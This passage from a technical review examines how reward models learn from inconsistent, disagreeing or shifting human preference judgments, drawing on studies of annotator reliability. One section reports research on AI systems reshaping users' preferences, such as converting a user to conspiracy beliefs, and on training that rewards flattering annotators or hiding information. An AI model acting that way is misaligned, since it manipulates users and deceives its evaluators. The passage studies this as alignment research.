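Developers can instead record the context and make it an input to the reward model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current reward function from a few example choices, so that developers don't have to retrain it whenever preferences change. Under its theory, identifying the reward requires response times as well as choices, and the examples have to come from the right context. Developers also still have to decide which parts of the context should affect the reward. They would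 want to remove the effect of an answer's position on the screen, but an annotator's mood might be a good reason to want a different answer.

### When annotators disagree

An annotator's identity is hidden context too, so pooling different people's judgments has the same effect as pooling judgments made in different moods. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses its customers' feedback to train a chatbot for college applicants. A few customers urgently need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most would rather see something else. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but the reward model scores it 1.4 points below leaving the grant out.

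With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to another answer drawn at random. To see why, suppose that each answer can have any score and that the data are unlimited. When the average loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

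average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y over z) over z,

where z stands for the other answers. The right side is the Borda count of y. For a given set of scores, the left side gets larger as r(y) does, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | How often annotators prefer it | Borda count | Fitted reward (A set to 0) |
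|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The reward model puts B first and predicts that 58% of annotators will choose it over A, but only 40% do. This result may be acceptable, since B is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. But a developer who thinks the model has measured average utility is mistaken, because the rankings don't record how much anyone prefers one answer to another.

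If C is only a clumsier wording of B, the result is harder to defend. Without C, A would come first by 0.41 points, so adding a poor copy of B makes B win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the set. Developers must decide how to measure resemblance, and the proof assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random. The example of Paris plus a dollar shows that people can choose very reliably between nearly identical options. Here everyone prefers B to C, and B still comes first even if B and C together get only as much weight as A.

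Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. If the people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

### Learning preferences without a scalar reward

Some methods don't use scores. Nash learning from human feedback uses the probabilities that people prefer one answer to another, and looks for the mix of answers whose lowest chance of being preferred to any other answer is as high as possible. For a single prompt, voting theorists call this mix a maximal lottery, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes as a goal for alignment. In the example with A, B and C, a language model trained this way would always give A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

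Nash learning can also represent circular preferences. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Nash learning produces each answer a third of the time, but its underlying preference model retains the two-thirds probability for each of those choices.

It doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences, though, and would never mention the Pell Grant in the example above. Halpern and colleagues report how large the resulting loss of average utility can be if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with differences in utility multiplied by η. When η is large, so that choices contain little noise, the best possible average utility can be at least about η times that of the answer with the highest fitted reward. No method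 that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves that limit. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

Collecting more data from each annotator would help, because with only one comparison each, a group in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as a group split evenly between strong opposite preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify how many people hold each kind of preference, if the preferences have a fairly simple structure. Echenique and colleagues use response times for a similar purpose.

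### When judging changes the annotator

On the change account, the labels depend on the order in which people gave them. Suppose an annotator likes two styles of answer equally, and each choice adds 0.5 to the value of the chosen style and subtracts 0.5 from that of the rejected one. The first choice is equally likely to go either way. It leaves a gap of 1 between the two values, so the probability that the annotator repeats the choice is 0.73. If they do, the gap grows to 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. The first three choices all match 64% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

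A reward model trained on this person's later choices may fit a strong preference that began with a random choice. If it is trained on thousands of such people, the random choices cancel out and the fitted difference in reward between the options is zero, even though hardly any of these people are still indifferent after many choices.

The other pairs an annotator judges also affect their choices. If they first choose one style over something much worse, that style's utility rises by 0.5, and they will then choose it 62% of the time over a style that started with the same utility. The updates in this example are deliberately large. In the lottery experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Granic, easy choices like this had almost no effect on later ones.

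Annotators may also change for reasons unrelated to their own choices. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who rate an AI agent as it learns reward it at first for trying, but later expect results. In its longer tasks, similar behaviour got inconsistent ratings, which fits this explanation but could also be noise. Comparing two behaviours side by side would avoid part of the problem, because a higher standard that lowers both ratings equally does not change which is better.

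If preferences drift, old labels gradually become misleading. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that lets the reward function drift and gives old comparisons exponentially less weight. It keeps the harm from drift within a proven limit, while standard DPO gets worse. But the weighting also makes estimates less precise. If each comparison has 1% less weight than the next one, even unlimited data gives only as much precision as about 199 equally weighted comparisons. When people's preferences are stable and only their answers are noisy, this discards useful information.

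*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant has to use feedback on its actions if its user's preferences can switch. Without that feedback, even a single switch makes the expected number of mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the assistant updates after its first mistake following each switch, its mistakes grow at most in proportion to the number of switches. But the proof assumes that the feedback reveals the right action. If users give the wrong feedback 5% of the time, the same assistant will abandon a correct view of their preferences in about one task in twenty.

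### When the AI system changes what people want

An AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward function depend on a person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises the total score, judging each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

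Using only Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep him believing, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Retraining the reward model wouldn't necessarily help, since Bob would again say he wants conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people may not want, and others are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They think standard training on human comparisons resembles maximising a person's final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after it has had a chance to sway them. Training can therefore reward the language model for flattering annotators or hiding information from them.

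Developers can't settle which preferences should count by improving their statistics. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people in several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They argue that an AI system should follow changes of mind that come from reflection but ignore those caused by tiredness. To do that, developers would need to know why someone's answers changed.

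### When an imperfect ranking is enough

Despite these problems, reward models often work. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such methods succeed on tasks where annotators mostly agree. If almost everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in almost any mood, Borda count, majority vote and average utility all rank the correct answer first.

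Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking can be right even when people are inconsistent. If hidden context adds independent noise to each answer's utility, with the same ordinary distribution for every answer, a standard reward model ranks answers by average utility. Its ranking fails for A and B because the difference in their utility is lopsided.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on what developers do with the scores. If a chatbot writes ten answers and shows the one with the highest reward, only the ranking matters. If developers use the scores to train the language model further, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. With λ at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the language model will still give the best answer most often, but its answers will be less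 varied because it will give that one 94% of the time instead of 67%.

The defence is weaker when developers search very hard for high scores. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the model will typically overrate the highest-scoring answer by about 3.2 points. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still overrate the few that training favours most.

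## How stable the judgments behind reward models are

An annotator may sometimes have no preference at the moment of choosing, though the noise, construction and change accounts all assume one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the data behind reward models contain many of them.

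In the earlier notation, a non-attitude is a response that consists entirely of e, the response error. If annotators without a view answer at random, their answers cancel out and the reward model learns no difference between the options. But if they tend to click on the left-hand answer or the longer one, the model may learn that habit.

### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues propose detecting non-attitudes and constructed preferences by repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the options and asking related questions. They tried the first two checks on existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored the answers AI systems gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the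 scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Neither figure is an error rate. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer to the same prompt. Another 70 involved different answers to the same prompt, and an annotator may well think one answer is better than another. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, but they don't explain why the totals are so different. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from pairs in which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful. By a stricter count that allows for this, annotators were inconsistent in 78 of the 673 cases (12%).

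The most useful results come from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words.

| Request | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

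Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences, because annotators seem to have reacted to the wording. This interpretation is plausible for the reactor prompts, where the first wording scored 15 points higher on average. But for the app prompts the averages hardly differ, so the individual shifts must have roughly cancelled out, as random errors would. To distinguish constructed preferences from random error, an experimenter would also need to know how much scores change when the wording stays the same.

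### Forty-four repeated ratings

PRISM does contain 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello". Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

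These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues left out repeats with similar scores, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a set selected for inconsistency. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it largely follows from one of their sorting criteria, which was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

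The scores barely distinguish non-attitudes, which had an average gap of 36.5 points, from constructed preferences, which had an average gap of 33.1. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two can produce identical behaviour, and ordinary noise could produce the same behaviour. A reply to "Hello" might also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

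Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency from each annotator's scores on different prompts about the same theme, such as privacy, rather than from repeated questions. They divided the variation in those scores by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores.

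Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, and another scores them at 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. If both annotators' scores vary by a similar amount overall, the first will look much less consistent, even if the prompts really range from harmless to dangerous and only the first annotator is distinguishing between them.

This also makes it hard to interpret their finding that annotators with below-median variation gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm judgments towards permissiveness, but lenient annotators may just use more of the scale within a theme. In their more detailed account, which uses random panels of five annotators, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the less variable half, and 11 when they came only from the more variable half. They don't report how many would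 have changed after removing half the annotators at random.

### Annotators who don't notice a swap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice, adapting earlier choice-blindness experiments that used photographs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of each person's choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. They did not object in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

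| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of 200 cases |
|---|---|
| They said this wasn't the answer they chose | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they originally chose | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Vague praise that would fit either | 35.5% |

The software recorded each choice before the swap, so if Ruth picks answer A, the label is A, whatever she reads on the next page. Her failure to notice the swap doesn't show that A was the wrong label or that she had no preference. She may have forgotten the exact text or assumed the website had a fault. Nine participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed it without saying so at the time. More of the reasons people gave fit the original answer than the swapped one, which suggests that many remembered something about why they had chosen it.

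The experiment also doesn't show that the swaps changed anyone's later labels, because Wu didn't ask people to judge the same pairs again. In the experiments with photographs, people did choose again and their choices shifted, so a similar effect is plausible here. But ordinary annotation doesn't involve secret swaps. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time. This is more direct evidence that the labels are unreliable, although different people may have wanted different things.

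### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after deliberately flipping some of the labels. Flipping 16% of the labels halved a small model's average reward margin, the gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers. A larger model's margin halved when 33% were flipped. The small model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

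The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If annotators choose an answer with probability p, flipping a random share s of the labels changes its apparent probability to

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

This is above one half whenever p is, as long as s is below one half. With enough data, the better answer therefore still ranks first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. But the margin shrinks. If p is 95% and s is 16%, the apparent probability is 81%, and the fitted difference falls from 2.9 to 1.4. A well-fitted model's margin should halve by the time a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the larger model's figure of 33% needs some other explanation.

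Wu is right that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss this. Strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, so rescaling the rewards won't fully restore the original differences. Some changes in ranking also don't show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model reversed its ranking on 11% of test pairs, but many of these reversals cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

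In another test, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu considers the first case more realistic, since annotators are least certain about close pairs. But an uncertain annotator would get close pairs wrong about half the time, and Wu made all of those labels wrong. These experiments show what unreliable labels could do, but neither this result nor the 91% from the swapping experiment measures how unreliable real labels are.

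### Asking annotators again

Studies that retest people's comparisons of AI answers are still small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

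The other 24 cases may include ties as well as reversals. If all were reversals and nobody's preference had changed, an error rate of 20% would explain them, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A lower error rate combined with some changes of preference would explain them equally well. Repeating pairs within the first session would have helped separate these possibilities.

Two other retests involved only one person each. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rescored some images after six months. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same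 places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar sequence shifted one step earlier or later, which independent slips would be unlikely to produce. However, this task involved interpreting texts rather than choosing between options.

People may also have good reasons to change their judgments. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that users often revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on the advice. They had learned how well it worked, so a revised rating may be more accurate even if the person's values haven't changed.

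### Whether attention checks are enough

Studies of choices between hypothetical kidney patients provide the best evidence against one reply to Ghafouri and colleagues, that inconsistent annotators are just not paying attention and developers should screen them out. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated six pairs twice per session, over up to ten sessions, with 82 people. It excluded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when almost everyone agreed about a pair, but only 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided.

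Inattention should cause mistakes on both kinds of pair. Slips of the finger can't explain much either, because people had to confirm each choice and changed it less than 2% of the time. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't count against the noise account as a whole, which also covers honest misjudgments.

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern from random noise alone.

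Their evidence of change over time is better. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. A fixed preference with constant noise wouldn't produce this. They also report that the least consistent people greatly changed how much weight they gave different features. That result is weaker, because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and noisy answers would also make the estimated weights change.

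Keswani and colleagues repeated each of the six pairs both within and between sessions, but their main measure pools the two kinds of repeat. Comparing the reversal rate within sessions with the rate between sessions, as Birnbaum did with gambles, would help separate brief errors from slower changes without a new experiment.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of similar choices, offers some support for the construction account. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Annotators who only click on an answer might not reconsider.

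### Whether better noise models are enough

Another reply is that developers can keep the standard approach and model the noise in more detail. For example, *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores each annotator's reliability by combining how often they agree with themselves and with others.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but might keep a constructed preference and record the context that produced it. A single reliability score can't distinguish the two. A richer model could include separate terms for wording, order and earlier choices, so the objection doesn't rule out noise models in general. But the developer can estimate those terms only if the data contain the right variation, and one judgment per pair doesn't provide it.

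### A dataset that would separate the accounts

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting by showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. More expensive versions add reworded questions, changes of order and a retest after one or two weeks. However, the researchers use response times only to flag rushed work and don't randomise earlier comparisons, so their design can't test whether choosing changes later judgments.

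A fuller design could have 300 annotators complete three sessions, with the second and third taking place two days and two weeks after the first. Each session would have 60 tasks. Twelve pairs of AI answers, ranging from very close to clearly unequal, would appear twice in every session. For half of these pairs, chosen at random for each annotator, the second presentation would be identical to the first. For the others, either the instructions would be reworded or the two answers would swap sides. The identical repeats would provide the baseline that PluriHarms lacks.

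Another 24 tasks would test the effect of earlier choices. Before comparing answers A and B, an annotator would see A alongside a third answer, randomly chosen to be somewhat worse or somewhat better than A. The analyst would then compare everyone who saw the worse answer with everyone who saw the better one, whatever they chose, which avoids the selection artifact but dilutes the effect. Suppose annotators choose A 70% of the time over the worse answer and 30% of the time over the better one. If choosing A instead of rejecting it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose A later, the two groups will differ by only 4 points.

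The third answer might also affect the later comparison by drawing attention to something about A. So half the time, annotators would describe A and the third answer without choosing between them. Each session would include 12 of these tests and 12 ordinary comparisons. The tests would give each of the four conditions about 2,700 observations. If the observations were independent, a difference of 4 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error.

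The software would record reading time separately from the time annotators take to answer once the question appears, because some people will decide while they read. A random half of the annotators would also have the option to answer "no preference", which would show whether reversals become rarer when people don't have to invent an opinion.

| Evidence | Noise | Construction | Change | Non-attitudes |
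|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats after minutes and after two weeks | Same reversal rate | More reversals after two weeks, if the same considerations stay in mind for a while | Depends on the choices in between | Same reversal rate |
| New wording instead of an identical repeat | No extra reversals | Extra reversals in a predictable direction | No extra reversals | No extra reversals, unless the wording triggers a habit |
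| A worse or better third answer beforehand | No effect | Possible effect, with or without a choice | Effect only after a choice | No effect |
| Response times | Slower for close pairs | Slower for close pairs | Slower for close pairs | Unrelated to the quality of the answers |

The data still couldn't distinguish an annotator like Tess, who forms a new preference every time, from one like Ruth, who makes errors, unless the wording influenced Tess's choices. Practice could change error rates between sessions, so the analyst should compare early and late repeats within each session as well.

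Keeping people in the study may be harder than paying for it. At 50 cents per judgment, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the 54,000 tasks would cost about $27,000. But in the kidney study, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 900 annotators to end up with 300, and those who stayed might be more consistent than those who left.
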